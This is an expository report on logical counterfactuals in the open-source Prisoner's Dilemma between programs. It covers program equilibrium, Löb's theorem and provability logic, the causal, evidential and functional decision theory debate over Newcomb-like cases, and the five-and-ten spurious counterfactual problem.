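# Logical counterfactuals in the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs: should an agent model how its opponent would respond if it defected?

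## The question and the logic it needs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

Suppose each player is a computer program that receives the other's full source code before it moves. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the study of such encounters open-source game theory. A program can run its opponent or prove theorems about it. It can therefore try to work out what the opponent would do if the program itself cooperated or defected, and which move would give it the higher payoff.

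If a program in the Prisoner's Dilemma is deterministic and in fact cooperates, its code already settles that it cooperates, so "if it defected" supposes something logically false. A conditional with such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual, or counterpossible. Whether an agent should model its opponent's response to a defection depends on what such a conditional means.

All payoffs in this report come from *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). Each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

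| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In either column, defecting earns the agent exactly 1 more than cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone.

### Programs that read each other's code

The simplest programs ignore their opponent's code. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects, so when they play each other, CooperateBot gets 0 and DefectBot gets 3. Other programs base their move on the opponent's code. In the 1980s Ken Binmore considered players who were Turing machines (idealized computers) and exchanged their code before play, but he still held that cooperation was irrational. According to the history in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz,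 Christiano and colleagues, 2014), J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee then each described a program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector.

The idea entered mainstream game theory with Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*. His starting point was John von Neumann's observation that a computer program has two roles. A machine can execute it as a set of instructions, and a program can also read it as a file and compare it with other files. That makes the following a legitimate entry in the game: if my program is the same as the other player's program, cooperate; otherwise, defect. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. (A program can get hold of its own text by a standard self-reference trick that programmers call quining.)

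The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, while their designers play a larger game in which each chooses a program to submit. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither designer would gain by submitting a different one if the other designer's program stayed the same. Two CliqueBots form such a pair. If both designers submit CliqueBot, each program finds that the other's text matches its own, both cooperate, and each designer gets 2. If one designer submits any other text, the remaining CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so the designer who deviated gets at most 1 instead of 2.

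Two DefectBots are still an equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out, so open source code adds the cooperative equilibrium without removing the bad one. Tennenholtz also proved a far more general "folk theorem": in any such game, program equilibria can deliver every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least the minimum the others could hold that player to.

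CliqueBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Its weakness is that it compares only the source text. Renaming a variable in one of two CliqueBots, or writing it in a different encoding, makes the two defect against each other, although any competent reader would say that they embody the same policy. A designer can add a list of acceptable texts, but somebody has to draw up the list beforehand, and the program itself still doesn't work out which opponents deserve cooperation. Critch and colleagues report that earlier researchers judged the criterion too fragile for practical use. The folk theorem has the same problem because its proof relies on the same comparison of texts, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) observes.

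### Three readings of "what if I defected?"

A designer can sensibly ask what would happen if she submitted DefectBot, because she has not submitted anything yet and several programs are open to her. The question is harder to make sense of for the program she submits. Its code and input determine exactly one move, and Soares and Fallenstein concede that asking what would happen if it made another looks ill-defined at first glance. The question is still hard to avoid, because a program that chooses by comparing its options needs some value for the option it does not take.

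When a CliqueBot plays another CliqueBot with the same text, both cooperate and get 2. What would the first have got by defecting?

The causal counterfactual changes the agent's act and only what the act causes. Judea Pearl's method makes this precise by drawing a graph of causes, cutting the arrows that lead into the agent's action, setting the action to D and letting the effects follow. The two programs move independently, so the opponent's move stays at C and the agent gets 3. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of p. Soares and Fallenstein object that this calculation assigns a payoff to something that cannot happen, since one copy of a deterministic program never defects while the other, on the same input, cooperates.

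A second approach is program substitution, which replaces the agent with another program. If DefectBot takes the first seat, the remaining CliqueBot sees a text different from its own and defects, so DefectBot gets 1. This involves no paradox, because DefectBot really does defect and anyone can run the match to check. Program equilibrium relies on the same supposition, which is one reason it raises no logical difficulties. But the answer concerns a match that the agent is not in. If CooperateBot takes the first seat instead, CliqueBot defects again, and CooperateBot gets 0. CliqueBot defects because the other program's text is different, whether or not that program defects, so substitution can mistake the effect of a different text for the effect of defection.

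In the logical counterfactual, we suppose that this very program, with its text unchanged, outputs D. One argument is that the two texts still match and CliqueBot's instruction for matching texts is to cooperate, so the opponent cooperates and the agent gets 3. Another is that both players are the same text working on the same input and must give the same output, so the opponent also defects and the agent gets 1.

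Both lines of reasoning start from something true about the programs. The supposition contradicts the code, so we must give up some truth about them, and the supposition alone does not determine which. Updateless and functional decision theory (UDT and FDT), which choose as if setting the output of the agent's algorithm everywhere it is computed, follow the second line. That choice is sensible for identical programs, but the supposition doesn't force it, and it gives less guidance when the opponent only resembles the agent or reasons about it. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a program would break by outputting something other than its actual output, and how breaking them would affect other statements. They leave open whether these questions are meaningful.

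### Why a false premise implies anything

The agent can prove theorems, but the "if ... then" of ordinary mathematical logic, called material implication, is poorly suited to this question. "If A then B", written A → B, means only "not A, or B". It is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. So whenever A is false, A → B is true, whether or not B is.

When two identical CliqueBots play each other, the first one cooperates. As material conditionals, "if it defects, it gets 3", "if it defects, it gets 0" and "if it defects, it gets a million" are all true. They are true because the agent does not defect, and they carry no information about what defecting is worth.

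If we add the supposition as a premise and deduce what follows, we can prove any statement, so this does not avoid the problem. Suppose that A is false, and we add A as a premise anyway. Then "A or B" follows from A, for any B. But not-A also holds, which rules out A, so B follows. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

People seem able to reason sensibly about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Soares and Fallenstein mention the conjecture that P = NP, roughly the claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts think it is false. People can still see that if it were true, and the algorithms were fast in practice, much of the cryptography that protects the Internet would fail. That claim would still make sense after someone proved that P ≠ NP. Formal logic alone provides no way to rank it above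 "if P = NP, the Internet would be perfectly secure".

### Proofs about proofs

A program that searches for proofs needs a system to search in, usually Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. PA can be used to reason about software because numbers can encode any finite text, including programs and proofs. "DefectBot outputs D when it receives this code" thus becomes a statement about numbers, which PA can prove. The search doesn't have to be efficient. Critch and colleagues have their programs go through all strings up to some length in alphabetical order and check whether each is a valid proof. Ten characters are too few for a proof that DefectBot defects, but they think a billion are plenty.

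Since proofs are numbers too, PA can express claims about what PA proves. The notation □A ("box A") stands for the statement that PA proves A. The box obeys three rules, which the logician Martin Löb set out in the 1950s:

1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
3. PA proves that □A implies □□A.

The first rule holds because a proof is a finite object that PA can check line by line. The second holds because one can chain proofs together, and the third is the first rule proved inside PA.

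PA does not prove in general that □A implies A, which would be a natural fourth rule, although nearly everyone who uses PA believes that what it proves is true. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and ¬ means "not". So □⊥ is the statement that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ is the statement that it is consistent. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA does not prove ¬□⊥ if PA is consistent.

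This limitation affects programs that read each other. PA proves that DefectBot defects, since the code contains a single instruction. But as Barasz and colleagues note, PA does not prove that it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including "DefectBot cooperates", and PA cannot rule out that it is inconsistent. PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove that no such proof exists. If PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would prove a contradiction, since it also proves that DefectBot defects, and the new axiom rules that out. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so PA+2 adds that as a further axiom, and so on.

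### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability, in effect "PA proves this sentence", is true. Consistency alone does not seem to settle this, because the sentence could be either provable and true or unprovable and false without any apparent contradiction. Löb found that PA proves every such sentence. This follows from his more general result that if PA proves "□A implies A", then PA proves A.

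So PA vouches for its own reliability about A only where it can already prove A outright. The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives in a slightly different order, needs one ingredient from outside the three rules. Gödel's diagonal lemma is a device for building self-referential sentences, and it supplies a sentence B that PA proves to be equivalent to "□B → A". In words, B amounts to "if PA proves me, then A". Assume that PA proves □A → A. PA then proves each of these lines:

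1. B → (□B → A), by the construction of B.
2. □B → □(□B → A), from line 1 by the first two rules.
3. □B → (□□B → □A), from line 2 by the second rule.
4. □B → □□B, by the third rule.
5. □B → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □B → A, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. B, because line 6 is exactly what B is equivalent to.
8. □B, from line 7 by the first rule.
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is ⊥. The assumption becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which means that PA is consistent, and the conclusion becomes ⊥. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction.

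Suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and its opponent works the same way. (Barasz and colleagues call such a program FairBot.) Each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, but Löb's theorem can be used to prove that both cooperate.

It is less certain how far this carries over to real programs, which must stop searching at some point. Barasz and colleagues state their theorems for searches without a length limit and say that bounded versions will hold with suitable settings. Critch and colleagues, writing eight years later, call that line of work highly promising but find it unclear whether existing results in logic cover all the agents in question.

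### Evaluating boxes on a chain of worlds

Statements built only from boxes, ⊥ and the ordinary connectives can be checked mechanically, which avoids writing a nine-line proof for every match. These statements form the language of Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that GL captures exactly what PA can prove about its own provability in that language. As Arbital's *Provability logic* explains, a formula is a theorem of GL if and only if it is true throughout every finite model of a certain kind. Each model consists of "worlds", some of which "see" others. No world sees itself, and if one world sees a second and the second sees a third, the first also sees the third.

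A match between two fully specified proof-searching programs requires only formulas without free variables, and for these a single chain of worlds, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, is enough. "And", "or", "not" and → have their ordinary meanings at each world. □A is true at a world if A is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so □A is always true there.

World 0 sees no worlds, so □A is trivially true there for every A, even ⊥. This world represents the possibility, which PA cannot exclude, that PA proves everything. At every higher world, □⊥ is false because that world sees world 0, where ⊥ is false.

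If a formula is true at every world, PA proves it. If it is true from world n upwards, PA+n proves it. Its truth value eventually stops changing as one moves up the chain, and this final value is the formula's actual truth value, provided that PA and its extensions prove only truths.

Henkin's sentence H, for example, is true at a world exactly when □H is true there. World 0 sees no worlds, so □H is true there, and so is H. World 1 sees only world 0, where H is true, so □H and H are true at world 1. World 2 sees worlds 0 and 1, where H is true, so H is true at world 2 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every later world. H is therefore true at every world, so PA proves it, as Löb's theorem requires. The self-reference causes no problem because H refers to itself only inside a box, so its value at each world depends only on worlds already evaluated.

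| Statement | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ (PA is inconsistent) | true | false | false | false, though PA cannot refute it |
| ¬□⊥ (PA is consistent) | false | true | true | PA+1 proves it, PA does not |
| H, where H is equivalent to □H | true | true | true | PA proves it |

The chain also shows when proof-based reasoning about one's own defection can be informative. PA proves "if the agent defects, then B" exactly when B is true at every world where the agent defects. If the agent cooperates at every world, PA proves the conditional for every B, including misleading conditionals that researchers call spurious counterfactuals. But an agent that in fact cooperates can still defect at world 0, because PA alone does not prove that it cooperates. The conditional then has real content, which depends on what the opponent does at world 0, a situation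 in which PA proves everything.

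## Playing against an exact copy

Two machines run the same deterministic program. Each receives the other's source code, finds that it matches its own, and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once without exchanging messages. Their outputs must match, so either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes, so it uses the same probability p that the other copy cooperates whether the agent cooperates or defects. The expected payoff is still 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so CDT recommends defection.

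In the opposing argument, both formulas are correct, but p has a different value in each. If the agent cooperates, its copy does too, so p is 1 and the agent gets 2. If the agent defects, p is 0 and the agent gets 1. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent may hold its copy's move fixed while varying its own.

Many decision theorists conclude that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy, though they accept that pairs of cooperators end up better off. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), lists this case among the situations in which, on the standard view, it would be better to be irrational.

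Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that CDT gives different advice at different times. Suppose an agent following CDT knows it is about to be copied and will then play its copy. Before the copying, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because this would cause both future players to cooperate, which is worth 2 instead of 1. Once the copy exists, CDT recommends against the rewrite because it would affect only one player, even though neither the game nor the agent's preferences have changed. Some causal decision theorists accept this inconsistency as rational, as Yudkowsky and Soares report in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017).

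### Newcomb's problem

The same disagreement arose earlier over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only box B, and has otherwise left it empty.

Agents who take one box find the million 99% of the time, so they average $990,000. Agents who take both find it 1% of the time and always get the extra $1,000, so they average $11,000. CDT still recommends taking both because the predictor has left, so the choice can't change the chance p that box B is full. Taking one box is therefore worth $1,000,000p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

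David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the Prisoner's Dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner", and that the two puzzles differ only in inessential details. Each player's move takes the place of the prediction that determines what is in the other player's box.

The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit this description exactly. Defecting always adds 1 to a player's payoff, and the other player's cooperation always adds 2. It is as if each player had two boxes, with 1 in box A and either 2 in box B if the other player cooperates or nothing if not. A player who cooperates takes only box B and gets 2 or 0, while a player who defects takes both boxes and gets 3 or 1.

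This correspondence does not settle which choice is right. Lewis called defecting "ratting" because he considered it rational, though he granted that this was controversial. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, also favours taking both boxes in a single round, and taking one box only if the problem repeats indefinitely. The correspondence also matters little when the opponent is a stranger whose move is no guide to the agent's own. Such an opponent is like a predictor who tosses a coin, and nobody thinks it wise to leave $1,000 behind in that case.

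### Conditioning on the act or changing the algorithm

To evaluate an option it will not take, an agent has to imagine a world in which it takes that option. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) compares decision theories by how much of the actual world each one changes along with the act.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an act as evidence and evaluates it by the expected payoff given that the agent performs it. The copy is certain to make the same choice as the agent, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. EDT therefore recommends cooperation.

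This method can fail for an agent that knows its own code. If the agent works out that it will cooperate, it assigns probability zero to defecting, and the usual definition of conditional probability then leaves probabilities conditional on defecting undefined. Adding a little uncertainty about the act only partly helps, because it introduces misleading correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse its choice and make a $1,000 medical check necessary. If the agent almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so EDT recommends taking the $1. Schwarz disputes part of this criticism. He sees no reason why EDT should force an agent to do whatever it is certain of doing, since many philosophers accept conditional probabilities for events of probability zero.

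Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines two ideas. First, an agent chooses a policy, a complete mapping from observations to actions, without first updating on what it has observed. Second, it evaluates that policy as the output of an algorithm, so when it supposes a different output, it supposes that output everywhere the algorithm runs. In the twin game, both copies make the same observation, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a move, and only the second idea matters. If the algorithm outputs C, both copies cooperate, and if it outputs D, both defect. A UDT agent chooses C because its own payoff is then 2 instead of 1, without any concern for the other player's payoff.

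Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the same answer here. An FDT agent asks which output of its own decision function would yield the best outcome. To make this precise, Yudkowsky and Soares use Judea Pearl's method of intervening on a graph, but they intervene at a different point.

The causal graph of the twin game has three nodes: the agent's move, the opponent's move and the agent's payoff. Each move has an arrow to the payoff, and no arrow connects the moves. CDT sets the agent's move to D and leaves the opponent's node alone. Soares and Fallenstein's logical graph adds a fourth node for the output of the algorithm that both machines run, with an arrow to each move. Setting this node to D makes both moves D and gives a payoff of 1, while setting it to C gives a payoff of 2.

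The graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape. One arrow leads from the algorithm's output to the agent's act, and another leads to the prediction, which determines what is in box B. The predictor computed the same function before the agent did, so no signal travels back in time.

### Subjunctive dependence

The arrows out of the algorithm's node represent a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. Calculators built separately by humans and aliens would also agree, so the match doesn't require a shared history.

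Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. Things that match only by coincidence are not subjunctively dependent. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not change the color of the one in Tokyo.

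FDT therefore keeps only the links that run through causes or shared functions. Another of their cases shows how this differs from EDT. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She receives a letter from an honest and perfect predictor, who sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or she has termites and will not pay. After she receives it, paying would prove that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

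Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT makes the opposite mistake and breaks links that it should keep. They compare varying your own act while holding the prediction fixed to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Schwarz replies that CDT supposes nothing impossible. When he asks what would happen if you took one box, he supposes that your decision function outputs one-boxing, and the prediction then turns out to be wrong.

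If two programs are exact copies, one machine can output D while the other outputs C only if something differs between the machines, such as a hardware fault or a late change to one machine's code. Such events are possible, and CDT handles them well. As Soares and Fallenstein note, anyone who can reprogram one copy after the copying should make it defect. But that calculation gives the value of tampering with one machine. The two sides disagree about whether it also gives the value of the program's own choice.

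### When the copy is less than exact

Identical programs can act differently if they are allowed to toss coins, but Topper points out that both still make the same decision about whether to toss. Suppose both copies cooperate with probability r, using separate coins. The agent's expected payoff is 2r² for mutual cooperation, plus 3r(1 − r) for the cases where only the agent defects, plus (1 − r)² for mutual defection. This simplifies to 1 + r, which is highest when r is 1, so an agent that sets the common policy gains nothing by randomizing.

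Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Their graph for this case adds a node X for the random event, with an arrow from X to the opponent's move. Cooperating earns 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average and defecting earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so cooperating is still better. For a matching rate q, cooperating earns 2q on average and defecting earns 3 − 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above 75%. The break-even accuracy with Newcomb's amounts is only 50.05%, because box B may hold a thousand times as much as box A, while here the opponent's cooperation adds only twice as much to the agent's payoff as defecting does. CDT recommends defection at every matching rate, including 100%.

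If the opponent computes the same function with different code, subjunctive dependence still holds by definition, and cooperation is still worth 2. A CliqueBot would defect against this opponent because its source code differs. But an agent can use the dependence only if it knows about it, and Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognize its own algorithm if it were written in another programming language or deliberately obfuscated. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function.

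In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two devices run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign when an ordinary one wouldn't, and omits it when an ordinary one would show it. If people there read the minus sign in the usual way, the calculator computes the negative of each answer. If they read it the opposite way, it computes the usual answers in a different notation. The device is physically the same in both cases, so he concludes that whether it runs the "same algorithm" as an ordinary calculator depends on interpretation.

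This objection is serious for brains and other physical systems, but much weaker for a contest between submitted programs. The rules specify which output counts as cooperation and how each program receives its input, so two programs either give the same output on every input or they don't, even if nobody can find out which.

It is harder to say what an opponent that is merely similar to the agent would do if the agent defected. Soares and Fallenstein recognize that changing the agent's output must affect a program that copies it 80% of the time. They have no rule for a program that never refers to the agent but correlates with it, or that relies on a rough model of it. MacAskill gives the example of a predictor in Newcomb's problem who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. This predictor does not run anything like the agent's algorithm, so FDT seems to treat the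 link as merely statistical and recommend taking both boxes. He thinks most realistic predictors are of this kind, and that a theory motivated by one-boxing should not recommend two-boxing so readily.

Abram Demski, a defender of updateless theories who commented on MacAskill's essay, partly accepts the result. He says it is not clear that one-boxing is right when the predictor is so weak. He also suggests that dependence can be partial. For example, a fairy tale that 10% of Scots grew up with might be part of the reason a particular Scottish agent takes two boxes. If this agent had reached a different conclusion, the others who grew up with the tale might have too, which would shift the national average a little but perhaps not enough to change the prediction.

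MacAskill also objects that as a mere regularity gradually becomes more like a predictor, FDT's advice must flip at some arbitrary point. Demski answers that every theory of expected utility has such points, because a tiny change in value can reverse which option is best. That explains why the advice flips, but not why the values behind it jump. Against an opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time, the expected payoff from cooperating is 0.2 higher than from defecting if the match reflects real dependence, and 1 lower if it does not.

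An agent can smooth out the jump by assigning a probability w to the dependence being real. Cooperating is then better when 0.2w exceeds 1 − w, or when w is above five sixths. Against an exact copy, the threshold is one half. FDT does not yet include a method for determining w.

### Is cooperating with a copy good advice?

Schwarz calls FDT's recommendations in the twin game and similar cases "insane", but admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. His example is a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz answers that the blackmail has already happened, so you can no longer avoid it.

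Schwarz argues that whether FDT agents do better depends on what one counts. Among agents who already face blackmail, those who pay lose less. If one also counts how often each kind of agent faces blackmail, those who refuse can do better. A commenter on his essay replied that the situations in which FDT does worse are impossible if prediction is perfect, and otherwise rarer than those in which it does better. Schwarz accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is the right test of a rational choice.

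He also describes a case in which he thinks FDT does worse than CDT even on average. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So FDT recommends that he have children, and he ends up worse off than someone who follows CDT.

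Schwarz thinks twins can cooperate without a new decision theory, because a designer could build a CDT agent that cares about its twin. If each player values the sum of the two payoffs, cooperating yields 4 if the other cooperates and 3 if it defects, while defecting yields 3 and 2, so cooperating is better by 1 whatever the other does. But this solves a different problem, since the dilemma as posed concerns agents that care only about their own payoff. Schwarz's selfish CDT agent still defects against its copy.

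In MacAskill's sharper counterexample to FDT, an agent must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases simulated the agent, predicted it would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. The predictor explained this in a note, and nobody will ever predict the agent again. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's algorithm output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done so too and there would be no bomb. MacAskill regards this as a refutation, arguing that an agent that knows for certain what each option will bring should take the better one.

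Demski argues that a choice should be judged by the probabilities that held before the agent saw the boxes. By that measure, an agent disposed to take Left saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and complaining about the exception is like complaining about a good bet after losing it. Another commenter pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, its input differed from the agent's, and UDT allows an agent to take Left when it sees no bomb and Right when it sees one.

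The twin game is much less of a problem for the theory, because neither copy has seen the other's move when it chooses. An agent can agree with MacAskill about the bomb and still cooperate with its copy. MacAskill says that defecting can be the right act even when a cooperator is the right sort of agent to be, for instance because others can tell what sort of agent one is. For programs, this is close to the distinction between a submitted program and its designer. Even according to CDT, a designer should write a program that cooperates if it will play an exact copy of itself. It is unsettled whether that program then makes a mistake when it cooperates.

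### Supposing what is impossible

All of this takes the logical graph as given, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't say how to construct one. They say FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, which FDT requires agents to evaluate. Pearl showed how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has shown how to infer subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

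They considered avoiding the problem by program substitution, in which an agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. This fails in Newcomb's problem because the predictor studied the agent's actual function. For the prediction to match its action, the agent must suppose that the predictor treated the actual function as if it behaved like the substitute, which brings back the impossible supposition. Substitution works better against an exact copy, because one can replace both programs with DefectBot and calculate a payoff of 1 without supposing anything impossible. But someone must first decide to replace both programs, and that decision is easier when their text is identical than when a predictor is reasoning about the agent.

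Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the gap is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT agents also need only a narrow range of counterpossibles, such as how a prediction would differ if their algorithm had a different output, and people seem to reason about these fairly well.

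The analogy with mathematicians doesn't give FDT enough support. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician who supposes it false contradicts nothing she knows. But an agent that has worked out its own output must suppose something it knows to be false to consider a different output. As Schwarz observes, mathematicians suppose falsehoods to reach a contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a larger one, and reject the supposition. If suppositions about FDT's output work like that, everything follows from them, including that box B contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square.

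Schwarz adds that an agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of the axioms no longer has coherent probabilities, since the axioms rule out what it supposes. It is also unclear whether an agent that supposes a different FDT output in one problem may keep FDT's actual output in another. MacAskill argues that a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have no recognizable physics, and so nothing of value to compare. He considers FDT incomplete until someone gives an account of these suppositions.

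Demski agrees that the difficulty is very serious, and would consider it damning if another theory could avoid it. He doubts that any can, because EDT also fails once an agent can prove what it will do, and because he thinks causal counterfactuals in a mathematically described universe are ultimately claims about mathematics too. He answers the worry about incoherent probabilities with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. But he says it has so far produced only something close to EDT's conditionals.

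Philosophers disagree about whether counterpossibles can be informative. On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds to make the conditional false, so it is trivially true whatever B is. Timothy Williamson defends this consequence. Daniel Nolan, Francesco Berto and others reject it and extend the theory to impossible worlds. Nolan's best-known example concerns Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have cared. Williamson attributes such judgements to a rule of thumb that works well for possible suppositions but misleads us about impossible ones.

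If Williamson is right that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true, an agent whose program will output C can truthfully say that it would get 3 if the program output D, and also that it would get 0. The agent can't use such conditionals to rank its options, so it must suppose something else. Schwarz proposes "I am the kind of agent who chooses D in this problem", which is possible, since such agents exist. In the twin game, the agent must still decide whether its copy is that kind of agent too. Defecting earns 1 if the copy is and 3 if it isn't.

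If Nolan and Berto are right, counterpossibles can guide the choice, but the agent needs to know which impossible world is closest to the actual one. In one candidate, the program outputs D on both machines. In another, it outputs D on the agent's machine and C on its opponent's. Allowing impossible worlds does not by itself rank these two. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose the first, based on their logical graph. Soares and Fallenstein also tried replacing the graph with a search for proofs, which raises the question of what an agent can prove about a move it will not make.

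## The five-and-ten problem: reasoning about an action one will not take

An agent that searches for proofs can make the wrong choice even without an opponent. Suppose it can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It has its own source code and that of its environment, which is a short program that pays 5 if the agent takes the 5 and 10 if it takes the 10. For each bill, the agent looks for a payoff u such that PA proves "if I take this bill, I get u". It then takes the bill with the higher payoff.

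Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gave agents of this kind an imaginary device that tells them whether PA proves any given statement. An earlier version had stopped the search at a fixed proof length, and Slepnev objected that nothing in the problem determines that length.

The sensible statements "if I take the 5, I get 5" and "if I take the 10, I get 10" both have short proofs. The agent can still take the 5, because it may first prove a different statement about taking the 10.

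### A proof that the 10 is worthless

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out the argument line by line. Write F for "the agent takes the 5" and T for "the agent takes the 10". Suppose the agent tries the payoff 5 first when it considers the 5, and the payoff 0 first when it considers the 10. Its code makes this order plain, so PA can prove it. In slightly condensed form, PA then proves each of these lines:

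1. F → payoff 5, from the environment's code.
2. □(F → payoff 5), from line 1 by the first rule for the box.
3. (∗) The agent finds the proof of F → payoff 5, from line 2.
4. □F → □¬T, because the agent cannot take both bills.
5. □F → □(T → payoff 0), because ¬T makes every conditional that begins with T true.
6. (∗) □F → the agent finds the proof of T → payoff 0, from line 5.
7. □F → F, from lines 3 and 6, because the agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
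8. F, from line 7 by Löb's theorem.

PA proves only truths, so the agent does take the 5. The statement "if I take the 10, I get 0" is then true as a material conditional because the agent doesn't take the 10, and the agent doesn't take the 10 because it proved that statement. The statement is a spurious counterfactual, since nothing in the environment would pay 0.

The starred lines require knowledge of the search order. Once PA proves ¬T, it proves T → payoff u for every u, including the correct value of 10. The proof of T → payoff 0 affects the choice only if the agent reaches it before the others, and line 6 requires PA to prove that it does. The starred lines can't hold for every agent, because the same argument with the bills swapped would then prove T, and PA would be inconsistent.

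Some agents fail without any such knowledge. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that searches for a proof of a joint statement, "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10. Let P be the joint statement with x = 5 and y = 0. If PA proves P, a long enough search finds a proof with x greater than y, and the agent takes the 5. P is then true, because taking the 5 does yield 5 and the conditional about the 10 has a false premise. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent therefore takes the 5 whenever it searches for long enough.

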